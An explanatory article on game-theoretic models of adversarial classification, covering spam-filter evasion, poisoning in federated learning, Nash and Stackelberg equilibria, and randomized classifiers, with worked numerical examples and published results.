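# Games between a data manipulator and a classifier: optimal control, equilibrium and multi-agent reinforcement learning

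## What makes data manipulation a game, and which tools apply?

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose data come partly from people who want to mislead them. A classifier is a program that gives each item of data one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most learning methods assume that the source of the data does not respond to the classifier. Spammers break that assumption when they rewrite their messages to pass a filter, as do internet users who send decoy searches to blur the profile that advertisers hold of them. If the filter's operator then retrains it to catch the rewritten messages, the situation is a game in the mathematical sense, because the best choice for the spammer and the operator each depends on what the other does.

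The game has two players, a manipulator who alters data and a classifier, which here means both the model and whoever trains and runs it. The manipulator may be a criminal or a person protecting her own privacy, and the same mathematics applies in either case.

### What the manipulator can alter

A spam filter first turns each message into a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest scheme, every word in the vocabulary has one feature, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 otherwise. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the message is spam.

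Training means choosing the weights using messages that are already correctly labelled. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. Under the common logistic loss, a spam message that the filter rates 90 per cent likely to be spam adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the total loss, while one that it rates only 10 per cent likely adds about 2.30. The training algorithm searches for the weights with the smallest total loss, and retraining repeats the search on newer messages.

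*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In evasion, the manipulator changes an input to a trained filter but leaves the filter's weights unchanged, as when a spammer pads a message with harmless words. In poisoning, the manipulator adds or changes training examples so that training produces the wrong weights.

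Obfuscation differs from both in its purpose, which is to hide information from whoever analyses the data. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book on the subject, reviewed in *Obfuscation* (Franklin, 2015), defines it as the "deliberate addition of ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to hamper surveillance. *A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2016) gives the example of TrackMeNot, a browser extension that issues decoy search queries so that trackers cannot build an accurate profile. In the paper's game, users add noise before the learner trains, as in poisoning, but they benefit from the trained model's accuracy. Each user weighs that benefit against the loss from what the model reveals about them.

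An attack can also begin as evasion and later become poisoning. A message that gets past the filter on Monday is evasion. If the operator adds Monday's mail to the training data on Tuesday, the same message becomes poisoning because it affects the new weights.

### The terms of game theory, in one small game

Suppose a filter can inspect either the text of a message or its links, but not both, and a spammer can disguise one of the two. Spam gets through when the filter inspects the disguised part. Each message that gets through is worth 1 to the spammer and −1 to the filter's operator, and a blocked message is worth 0 to both.

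A strategy is a rule for choosing what to do, such as "disguise the text". A payoff is the number a player receives from a combination of strategies. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the filter always inspects text, the spammer's best response is to disguise text. The operator should then inspect links, the spammer should switch to disguising links, and the operator should go back to inspecting text, so no pair of fixed choices in this game is stable.

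A player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, half the spam gets through. Either choice does equally well against a coin toss, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.

This small game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It would become general-sum if disguising a message caused the spammer a loss without an equal gain for the operator, or if the operator also lost something by blocking legitimate mail.

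A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first and foresees the best response of the other, the follower. An operator who publishes the rule "always inspect text" will see all the spam get through; one who publishes the coin toss still stops half of it. In symbols, if $BR(c)$ is the manipulator's best response to a filter $c$, and $U_C$ is the classifier's payoff, the leading classifier chooses

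$$c^*=\arg\max_c\; U_C\bigl(c,\,BR(c)\bigr).$$

Pawlick and Zhu point out that the calculation reverses the order of play. It starts with the follower's response to every commitment the leader could make, then moves to the leader's choice among those commitments.

Three more terms apply to games played over time. The state is what one must know about the system now to predict how later actions will affect it, such as the filter's current weights. A Markov game is a game over time in which the players' actions jointly change such a state. If the spammer chooses today's messages and the operator chooses how to retrain on them, the two choices together determine tomorrow's weights, and with them tomorrow's payoffs. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight and what the player actually earned. Suppose 100 spam messages arrive, 70 with disguised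 text and 30 with disguised links, and the filter always inspects text. It stops only the 30 whose text is not disguised. Always inspecting links would have stopped the other 70, so the regret is 40 messages.

### The 2004 model of adversarial classification

An early formal statement of the contest came from Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*. Spam was their test case. A message $x$ has a true class $y$, the manipulator turns it into $A(x)$, and the filter gives it the label $C(A(x))$. The manipulator can alter only spam, and each change of a feature has a price. Writing $W$ for the total price of the changes and $u_M$ for what the manipulator earns from a label, the expected payoff is

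$$U_M=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\bigl[u_M\bigl(C(A(x)),y\bigr)-W\bigl(x,A(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The classifier's payoff has the same form as the manipulator's, with its earnings $u_C$ replacing $u_M$ and the cost of measuring features replacing $W$. For email, that cost is close to zero.

In the experiments, the manipulator earned 20 for each spam message that got through and 0 otherwise. The classifier earned 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each legitimate email it blocked. With a penalty of 10, blocking a message has the higher expected payoff only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1.

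Dalvi and colleagues began with an ordinary naive Bayes spam filter, which assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. Each word raises or lowers a message's score depending on how common it is in spam relative to legitimate mail, and the filter blocks any message whose score passes a threshold.

Against this filter, the manipulator's best response is the set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold with the smallest loss of payoff, provided that loss is less than the 20 to be gained. Suppose a message scores 3 points above the threshold and each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1. If each word lowers the score by 0.5, six words suffice and the spammer nets 14. If each word lowers the score by only 0.1, the spammer would need thirty words and lose 30 to gain 20, so the message is sent unchanged. Finding the best set of changes is, in general,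 a form of the knapsack problem. No fast exact method is known for it, but rounding the scores allows a step-by-step solution to any desired precision.

The classifier then computes its own best response to this behaviour. For each message $x'$ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the manipulator would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_M(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

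This sum replaces the ordinary estimate of how often spam looks like $x'$. Under the new estimate, a message that looks like spam but that a spammer could easily have disguised is probably legitimate, because a spammer who plays the best response would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both responses on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail at 10, the filters missed the following numbers of the 481:

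| What the manipulator does | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Adds words, at a cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the manipulator added words at a cost per word, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the redesigned filter did as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail. The redesigned filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one blocked two. However, the test favored the redesigned filter, because it had the manipulator's exact costs and procedure built in, and the manipulator assumed it was facing the ordinary filter.

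That last assumption is why the result is not an equilibrium. The manipulator's strategy is a best response to the ordinary filter, and the new filter is a best response to that strategy. Nothing makes the manipulator's strategy a best response to the new filter, and a spammer who found out about the redesign would generally want to change again. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, make this criticism: each player in the 2004 model can adapt only once. (They also list the model among studies of poisoning, but Dalvi and colleagues assume a clean training set, so it is a model of evasion.)

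Letting both sides keep adapting does not necessarily solve the problem. When Dalvi and colleagues did this in the word-adding scenario, the classifier's average payoff kept alternating between two values. The spammer added the words that the current filter rated as most innocent. Those words then became common in spam, so the next filter no longer rated them as innocent and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they were rated as innocent again and the spammer went back to using them. Even here the spammer was simplified, because it modelled each new filter as another naive Bayes filter.

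Solving for the equilibrium directly is difficult. Dalvi and colleagues stated a theorem for one special case: if every possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But the calculation requires the exact probability of every possible message. The number of strategies is another obstacle. A vocabulary of five words allows 2⁵ = 32 different messages, and since a filter may label each of them either way, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different filters. More fundamentally, an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues thought highly unrealistic for spammers.

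### Which tool fits which situation

Later work has relaxed different parts of this model, and the appropriate mathematics depends on which part.

In the simplest version, only one side plans. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) treats the learner as a system that the manipulator controls. The learner's weights $w_t$ are the state, the manipulator's input $u_t$ is the next training example, and the learning algorithm is the update rule $w_{t+1}=f(w_t,u_t)$. The manipulator looks for the sequence of inputs that produces the desired weights with the least total effort. The learner only applies $f$ to each example it receives and makes no choices of its own, so there is no equilibrium to find.

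| Situation | Tool | Example with a spam filter | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side plans and the other follows a fixed rule | Optimal control | The filter retrains every night by a rule that the spammer knows | The cheapest sequence of actions |
| Both choose once, neither seeing the other's choice | Nash equilibrium | The operator keeps the settings secret, and the spammer writes the campaign in advance | A pair of strategies, often mixed |
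| One side commits first and the other observes it | Stackelberg equilibrium | The operator publishes the filter, and the spammer studies it | The leader's commitment and the follower's best response |
| Both steer a changing state | Dynamic game, such as a Markov game | The spammer picks messages and the operator picks how to retrain, both in view of the current weights | An action for each player in every state |
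| The same game recurs and the players remember | Repeated game | The same choices and payoffs return each day | A rule that ties today's action to past play |
| The game is too large to solve, or its payoffs are unknown | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Programs on both sides try out strategies and keep those that pay | Learned strategies, which still need a test of how close they are to equilibrium |

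The usual test for the last row is exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response against the proposed strategies. It is zero for both players at a Nash equilibrium.

Some problems fit more than one row. Zhu observes that poisoning a learner that trains only once, on a single batch of data, is both a one-step control problem and a Stackelberg game in which the manipulator leads by supplying the data and the learner follows by minimising its loss. The calculation is the same whether the learner is described as a fixed rule or as a follower giving its best response. The distinction matters when the learner's designer can choose the rule with the manipulator in mind.

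Dalvi and colleagues set aside methods for games with states because they considered classification stateless. This is true of a fixed filter, since how it classifies one message does not affect the next, but the game gains a state once the operator retrains the filter on mail that the manipulator helped to write.

Reinforcement learning, which finds good actions by trial and error, is useful even with a single planner. Zhu recommends it when the manipulator does not know $f$ but can probe the learner and observe its response. The problem is harder when both sides are learning programs, because what each learns about the other goes out of date as the other improves.

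### The modelling choices that decide the answer

Two models of the same spam filter can lead to different defences, usually because of a few assumptions made at the start. One that is easy to get wrong is how much the manipulator gives up by altering the data. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fraudulent email about a compromised account. It converts texts into vectors with BERT, a Google language model, and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Rewording the email while keeping its meaning gives a similarity of 0.992 to the original and a loss of 0.869 for the manipulator, where a lower loss means better evasion. A string of meaningless letters has a similarity of only 0.735 but a loss of 0.443. A model without limits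 on manipulation therefore predicts that spammers will send gibberish, and the filter is trained against messages that could never defraud anyone. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the gibberish.

The game depends just as much on what each side observes. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit queries, and gray-box if it falls in between. The 2004 model is white-box. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call its assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead study how much an attacker can find out about a filter from outside. Nash and Stackelberg play also differ in what the players observe, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses that difference to estimate what a defender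 loses by being transparent.

Models differ on who moves first. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, make the classifier the leader because an email filter is already in place when the spammer starts to edit, and they cite several earlier models in which the manipulator leads. Privacy models differ in the same way. Pawlick and Zhu let the learner announce a level of protection before users decide how much noise to add. In an earlier model of location privacy by Shokri and colleagues, the user acts first and the learner then tries to reconstruct the user's true position.

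How often each side adapts can by itself determine who moves first. If spammers revise their messages every hour and the operator retrains once a month, the filter is a fixed commitment for most of the month and the spammers are followers. If the operator retrains nightly on incoming mail without considering who wrote it, only the spammers are planning, and optimal control describes the situation better.

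Zero-sum models are easier to solve, but they assume that the manipulator's only aim is to harm the classifier. Benfield and colleagues report that Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who developed several of the early game models, objected to this assumption because a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not simply the opposite of sorting mail correctly. The same survey of earlier work classifies the 2004 model as zero-sum, but the model's payoffs contradict this. A missed spam message lowers the classifier's payoff by 1 and raises the manipulator's by 20, while a blocked legitimate email lowers the classifier's payoff by at least 10 and leaves the manipulator's unchanged.

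Even among general-sum models, differences in the payoffs change what a manipulator will do. In the 2004 experiments, a spam message earns nothing if the filter catches it, so a spammer who is certain to be caught has no reason to disguise the message. Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker keep the reward $R(v)$ of an attack $v$ even if the classifier detects it, but subtract a fixed penalty $c_d$ for detection. They have in mind cases such as malicious apps, which earn money for their owners before a store removes them. With a reward of 5 and a penalty of 3, the attack is worth making even if detection is certain, and the classifier can influence only which attack the manipulator prefers.

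## Why does equilibrium usually require both sides to randomise?

In the game of texts and links, both players tossed a fair coin because the game was symmetrical. When the stakes are unequal, they still randomise, but not with even odds. Suppose a manipulator chooses whether to attack a classifier and the classifier's operator chooses whether to run a defence, neither seeing the other's choice. An attack gains the manipulator 10 if the defence is off and 2 if it is on, and the operator loses the same amount. Attacking also reduces the manipulator's payoff by 4, and defending reduces the operator's by 2. The table gives the operator's payoff first and the manipulator's second.

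| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −4, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Do not defend | −10, 6 | 0, 0 |

A player who always makes the same choice follows a pure strategy, and no pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the operator leaves the defence off, the manipulator attacks and gains 6. The operator then does better to defend, losing 4 instead of 10. The manipulator loses 2 by attacking a defended classifier, so it stops. Once the attacks stop, the operator saves 2 by switching the defence off again.

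Suppose the operator defends with probability $d$. Attacking then earns the manipulator $-2d+6(1-d)=6-8d$ on average, while not attacking earns 0. The manipulator therefore always attacks if $d$ is below 0.75, never attacks if $d$ is above 0.75, and is willing to randomise only if $d$ is exactly 0.75. If the manipulator attacks with probability $a$, defending earns the operator $-4a-2(1-a)=-2-2a$ on average, while not defending earns $-10a$. These are equal when $a=0.25$, so the operator is willing to randomise only then. At equilibrium, the operator defends three times in four and the manipulator attacks one time in four. The manipulator's payoff is 0 and the operator's is −2.5.

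Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. If the cost of defending rises from 2 to 4, the operator must still defend with probability 0.75, because the manipulator's payoffs have not changed and it would attack every time at any lower defence rate. The attack rate doubles to 0.5, and the operator's payoff falls to −5. If the attack cost rises to 6 instead, the operator defends only half the time, while the attack rate stays at 0.25 and the operator's payoff at −2.5.

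### A poisoning game with the same structure

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of this form. Vehicles send each other short safety messages about their position and speed, and each vehicle trains a small neural network to recognise false ones. In federated learning, the vehicles share and average their networks' weights but do not share their data. A manipulator who controls some of the vehicles alters a tenth of the harmless training messages to resemble extreme malicious ones, but leaves their "harmless" labels in place. The networks then learn to classify such messages as harmless. The defender looks for training messages whose features do not fit their labels, and relabels or removes them before training.

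In simulations, the attack succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew, unless the defence was running, in which case success stayed low. Accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed either way. The manipulator's gain in the game is the probability of success, $r_N$ without the defence and $r_D$ with it. If $c_A$ and $c_D$ are the costs of attacking and defending, and $\Delta=r_N-r_D$ is the harm that the defence prevents, the mixed equilibrium is

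$$P(\text{defend})=\frac{r_N-c_A}{\Delta},\qquad P(\text{attack})=\frac{c_D}{\Delta}.$$

With gains of 10 and 2 in place of probabilities, these formulas give the 0.75 and 0.25 found above. Other costs lead to other equilibria:

| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below $r_D$ | Below $\Delta$ | Always attack, always defend |
| Below $r_N$ | Above $\Delta$ | Always attack, never defend |
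| Above $r_N$ | Any | Never attack, never defend |
| Between $r_D$ and $r_N$ | Below $\Delta$ | Both randomise |

Both sides randomise only when the attacker gains by attacking an undefended network but not a defended one, and the defence costs less than the harm it prevents. In all other cases, one player has a choice that is best whatever the other does, and the other player responds to it.

Attacks stop altogether only when their cost exceeds $r_N$, which the defence does not affect. A stronger defence lowers $r_D$, so some manipulators who would have attacked every time now attack only sometimes, and less often as $\Delta$ grows. Sagduyu and colleagues conclude more broadly than these formulas support that a stronger defence moves the system towards equilibria without attacks. They calculated the equilibria from measured success rates, with the number of compromised vehicles fixed in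 advance, and their simulations included no players who adapt.

### Two classifiers and three points

An operator usually has more to choose from than "on" and "off". Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, illustrate the choice between two classifiers with data at three points on a line. Half the data are negatives, all at 0. The other half are positives, split evenly between −1 and +1. The manipulator can move each item by up to 1. The operator's two classifiers are

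$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12,$$

and each answers "positive" where its formula is above zero. So $f_1$ answers "positive" only to the left of −½, and $f_2$ only to the right of ½.

Without manipulation, each classifier gets a quarter of the data wrong, because $f_1$ misses the positives at +1 and $f_2$ misses those at −1. The adversarial risk, which is the error rate after the manipulator has made the most damaging moves, is 1 for either classifier. Against $f_1$, the manipulator moves the negatives from 0 to −1 and the positives from −1 to 0. $f_1$ then misclassifies both groups, as well as the positives at +1, which it already got wrong.

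Suppose the operator instead picks one of the two classifiers at random for each item, with equal probability. Moving the positives, which are half the data, to 0 still defeats both classifiers. But the manipulator cannot move a negative to any point where both classifiers are wrong about it. Only $f_1$ errs at −1 and only $f_2$ errs at +1, so the attack on the negatives works half the time. The adversarial risk falls to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

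For this to be an equilibrium, the manipulator must randomise too. If the negatives always went to +1, the operator could use $f_1$ every time and cut the risk to ½. When half of them go each way, both classifiers have a risk of ¾, so the operator gains nothing by favouring one. Either move does equally well against the operator's even mixture, so the manipulator randomises only to stop the operator from exploiting a predictable choice.

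The example depends on the operator having only these two classifiers. If the operator averages their formulas, $x$ cancels out and leaves −½ everywhere, so the resulting classifier labels everything negative. No manipulation can change its output, and it misclassifies only the positives, so its adversarial risk is ½. The manipulator can force a risk of ½ on any classifier by moving all the data to 0, where positives and negatives become indistinguishable. Labelling everything negative and moving everything to 0 are therefore best responses to each other and form an equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

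### When does an equilibrium exist?

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, though it may require at least one player to randomise. His theorem does not cover a manipulator who can shift the pixels of an image by any small amount, because this manipulator has infinitely many possible attacks.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that one infinite game of this kind has no pure equilibrium. The operator may choose any classifier that takes the sign of a continuous function, and the manipulator may move each input by a limited distance. The manipulator's payoff is the error rate minus a penalty, which grows with either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved. The game is zero-sum, so the penalty adds to the operator's payoff.

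The penalty gives the manipulator a reason to move only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. These moves clear those inputs' class from a strip along the boundary. Even a few inputs of the other class then form the majority in the strip, so the operator's best response is to relabel it as that class. The manipulator's old moves now incur the penalty without causing errors, so the manipulator changes them, and the two sides never settle.

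Without a penalty for moving inputs, a pure equilibrium can exist. Suppose the two classes form equal bell curves with means at −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1, so the best boundary is at 0. A manipulator who can move inputs by 0.5 shifts both curves towards the middle, to −1.5 and +1.5. The error rate rises from about 2.3 to 6.7 per cent, but the best boundary is still at 0, so the operator has no reason to change the classifier. Most of the manipulator's moves achieve nothing because they leave inputs on the same side of the boundary, but without a penalty the manipulator has no reason to stop making them. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological, since real manipulators rarely alter data for no benefit.

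The theorem shows that no deterministic classifier is the best response to the attack it provokes, though one may still have the lowest possible worst-case error. In adversarial training, a standard defence, the operator generates altered inputs that fool the current classifier and then trains on them. In the game with a penalty, the best attack therefore changes after every such round.

Meunier and colleagues remove the penalty and let both sides randomise. Let $\mu$ be the operator's probabilities over classifiers, $Q$ a distribution of data that the manipulator can produce within the distance limit, and $\ell$ the loss. They prove that

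$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell].$$

On the left side of the equality, the manipulator responds to the operator's probabilities, and on the right, the operator responds to the manipulator's. The equality means that neither gains from knowing the other's probabilities in advance. The proof works because the expected loss is linear in each side's probabilities. If the operator shifts a tenth of the probability from one classifier to another, for example, the expected loss changes by a tenth of the difference between the two classifiers' expected losses. This holds however erratically the loss varies with a single classifier's weights, and it lets the proof use a classical minimax theorem.

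The result requires a bounded loss and a mild form of continuity, which the plain error count satisfies for ordinary neural networks. A best attack distribution always exists, but a best mixture of classifiers may not, in which case the operator can get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium value without reaching it. An exact equilibrium exists if the operator chooses from a finite list of classifiers.

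Pure equilibria exist when both sides choose from a continuous range and their costs are convex. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer studied such games in their 2012 work on static prediction games, where the operator chooses the weights of a model of fixed form, such as logistic regression. Dritsoula and colleagues credit this line of work with identifying conditions under which the game has a unique pure equilibrium.

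A loss is convex in the weights if averaging two sets of weights never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. An operator with such a loss does not need to randomise, because averaging the weights of two models does at least as well against every attack as using each model half the time.

Suppose a spam filter gives a word a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and a spammer disguises a fraction $m$ of that word's occurrences. The filter minimises $w^2/2-w(1-m)$ and the spammer minimises $m^2/2-mw$. Disguising the word more often makes it less useful to the filter, and the spammer gains more from disguising it when the filter gives it more weight. The best responses are $w=1-m$ and $m=w$, which both hold only at $w=m=1/2$. In the attack-or-defend game, a best response jumps from "never" to "always" as the other side's probability passes a critical value. Here it changes gradually,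 so the filter can give the word half weight all the time instead of randomising between full weight and none.

A pure equilibrium exists if the players' costs are convex and continuous and their ranges of choice are bounded. A common further condition, which guarantees uniqueness, is that each player's cost curves strongly enough in that player's own choice to outweigh the influence of the other player's choice.

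Meunier and colleagues prove a related result for evasion. If the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of possible parameters is convex, the operator can do as well with a deterministic classifier as with a randomised one. They expect the result to be of limited use, because earlier work showed that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors when someone manipulates the inputs. It also doesn't apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights.

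These results do not conflict, because they concern different games. Even in the three-point example, the answer depends on the rules. With only $f_1$ and $f_2$ available, both sides must randomise. If the operator may also average the two formulas, a pure equilibrium appears. If the manipulator then incurs a small penalty for every move, that equilibrium disappears, because its classifier ignores the input and moving data would gain the manipulator nothing. The manipulator would leave the data alone, and the operator would go back to a classifier that uses $x$.

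### A defender who mixes over thresholds

An operator who has to randomise still needs to know which classifiers to mix. Dritsoula and colleagues work this out for their general-sum game, in which even a caught attacker keeps the reward, less the fixed penalty $c_d$. The operator cannot tell attackers from ordinary users. A proportion $p$ of the users it sees are attackers, and the rest behave according to a known distribution $P_N$. The operator loses $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm.

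The game is easier to solve than most general-sum games. The operator's loss from false alarms depends only on the operator's rule and on how ordinary users behave, so adding it to the attacker's payoff does not change what the attacker prefers to do. The addition makes the game zero-sum and leaves its equilibria unchanged, so the operator can find them by linear programming, a standard and fast method.

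The operator also needs to consider only a few classifiers. With 20 kinds of behaviour, there are about a million possible classifiers, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the operator needs only the 21 that flag every behaviour whose reward to an attacker is at or above some threshold. The payoffs depend on the operator's strategy only through the probability of detecting each behaviour. At equilibrium, that probability never falls as the reward rises, at least among behaviours that ordinary users also show, and the operator can produce any detection probabilities that fit this pattern by choosing the threshold at random.

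Suppose one in five apps in an app store is malicious. Malicious apps earn more by showing advertisements more aggressively, but some honest apps also show them aggressively. A malicious app loses 4 if it is detected, and the store loses 2 for each false alarm.

| Advertising | Reward if malicious | Honest apps at this level | Malicious apps at this level | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
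| Low | 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Medium | 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 3 | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The first two columns of numbers are given, and the last two are the equilibrium. The store produces its flagging rates by choosing a threshold at random. A quarter of the time it flags medium and high, a quarter of the time only high, and half the time nothing. If $r_i$ is the reward at level $i$, the formula for the probability of each threshold between the lowest and highest levels in use is

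$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d},$$

and in this example it also gives the probability for the highest threshold. Each step up in reward is matched by an equal step up in expected penalty, so a malicious app earns 1 at every level: at the high level, for instance, 3 − 4 × 0.5.

The malicious apps in turn have to leave the store indifferent about flagging. Their share at the medium and high levels is

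$$\alpha_i=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i),$$

which comes to twice the share of honest apps. They imitate honest apps, but only among the more profitable levels, and the remaining 20 per cent stay at the low level. If the cost of a false alarm falls to 1.5, the flagging rates do not change, but the malicious apps become more cautious, with 40 per cent at the low level. This is the same pattern as in the attack-or-defend game, where the operator's costs determined what the manipulator did.

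This game can also have an equilibrium without randomising. At a false-alarm cost of 7, the store would lose more by flagging honest apps than it could gain from catching malicious ones, even if every malicious app were at the high level. The store therefore flags nothing, and all the malicious apps advertise as much as they can.

The threshold result relies on the penalty for detection being the same for every attack. Dritsoula and colleagues mention tax fraud as an exception, because the fine depends on the amount misreported. Their model also does not cover spam that a filter blocks before anyone sees it.

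### When a fixed classifier does as well

The operator may gain nothing by randomising, even when the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A short argument proves that randomising brings the operator no advantage when there are only two labels, the manipulator faces no penalty for altering inputs, and the operator may use any classifier.

Suppose a randomised classifier answers "positive" to input $x$ with probability $p(x)$. The operator can turn it into a deterministic classifier by choosing a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and answering "positive" whenever $p(x)$ is above $t$. Take a positive input, and let $q$ be the lowest value of $p$ that the manipulator can reach from it. The randomised classifier gets this input wrong with probability $1-q$. The deterministic one gets it wrong if $t$ is above $q$, which is true for a fraction $1-q$ of the values of $t$. The same reasoning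 applies to negative inputs. Averaged over all values of $t$, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same adversarial risk as the randomised one, so at least one of them does no worse than the randomised one.

In the three-point example, the even mixture answers "positive" with probability ½ on both outer stretches of the line and never in the middle. Values of $t$ below ½ give a classifier that calls both outer stretches positive, with a risk of 1. Higher values give a classifier that calls everything negative, with a risk of ½. The mixture's risk is the average of the two, ¾, so the all-negative classifier has a lower risk than the mixture.

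The argument no longer holds if the manipulator is penalised for altering inputs. Pinot and colleagues prove that in their game with a penalty, for any deterministic classifier, there is a mixture that does better. They take the classifier, find the best attack on it, train a second classifier against that attack and use the second one a small part of the time. Suppose the manipulator loses 0.2 for each input it moves, and the operator uses the second classifier 15 per cent of the time. An alteration that fools only the second classifier succeeds with probability 0.15, which is too low to offset the penalty, so the manipulator leaves the input unaltered. A deterministic classifier cannot deter attacks this way, because a given alteration either always fools it or never does.

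The operator may also gain by randomising if the available classifiers are limited, as with $f_1$ and $f_2$. Meunier and colleagues tested this with ten randomly generated linear classifiers on artificial data. The negatives formed one cluster, and the positives formed two, 3 units away on either side. The best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the manipulator could move inputs by more than about 2 units. They also show that an optimal deterministic classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. They leave open exactly when randomising is necessary.

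In all these games the manipulator may know the operator's probabilities but does not know which classifier will classify the next input. A manipulator who sees the draw can attack whichever classifier is in use. The risk of the mixture is then the average of its members' risks, which cannot be lower than the risk of the best member. In the three-point example, the risk rises from ¾ back to 1. The operator must therefore make a new draw for every input, after the manipulator has submitted it. Retries also weaken the defence. If an altered input gets through half the time and the manipulator can submit it five times, at least one copy gets through with probability 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97 per cent.

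### Computing a randomised classifier

For a fixed list of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal mixture. It starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under that attack and moves weight away from the classifiers with the highest losses. With $L$ classifiers and a maximum loss of $M$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within $2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum, plus an allowance for errors in finding the attacks. For four classifiers and a maximum loss of 1, the first term falls to 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. Finding the best attack is the difficult step, since no fast exact method is known in general.

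With neural networks, the operator also has to train the members of the mixture, not just weight them. Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the second network a fifth of the time. Under one common attack, the mixture classified 55 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a single network with adversarial training. On unaltered images it was slightly worse, at 80 per cent against 83. Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks in turn against attacks on the whole mixture. They reported a gain of just over one percentage point, and training four networks took about twelve times as long. They cautioned that the computation the experiments required made precise conclusions difficult.

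*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares both methods with its own, FRAT. FRAT updates the networks and their weights together, and adds random noise to the attacks it trains on so that the simulated manipulator randomises too. The paper proves that an idealised, continuous-time version of FRAT converges to a mixed equilibrium. The working algorithm approximates that version with a handful of networks and several shortcuts, so the proof does not cover it directly.

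The comparison used two attacks that search for errors with different loss functions. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Networks | Unaltered images | First attack | Second attack | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
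| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

The large gain that Pinot and colleagues had reported disappeared. Their mixture was the best of the four against the first attack, which used the same loss function as the mixture's training, and the worst against the second. Against both attacks combined, it did worse than a single network. The mixture trained with Meunier and colleagues' method also did slightly worse than the single network, although it did a point better on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

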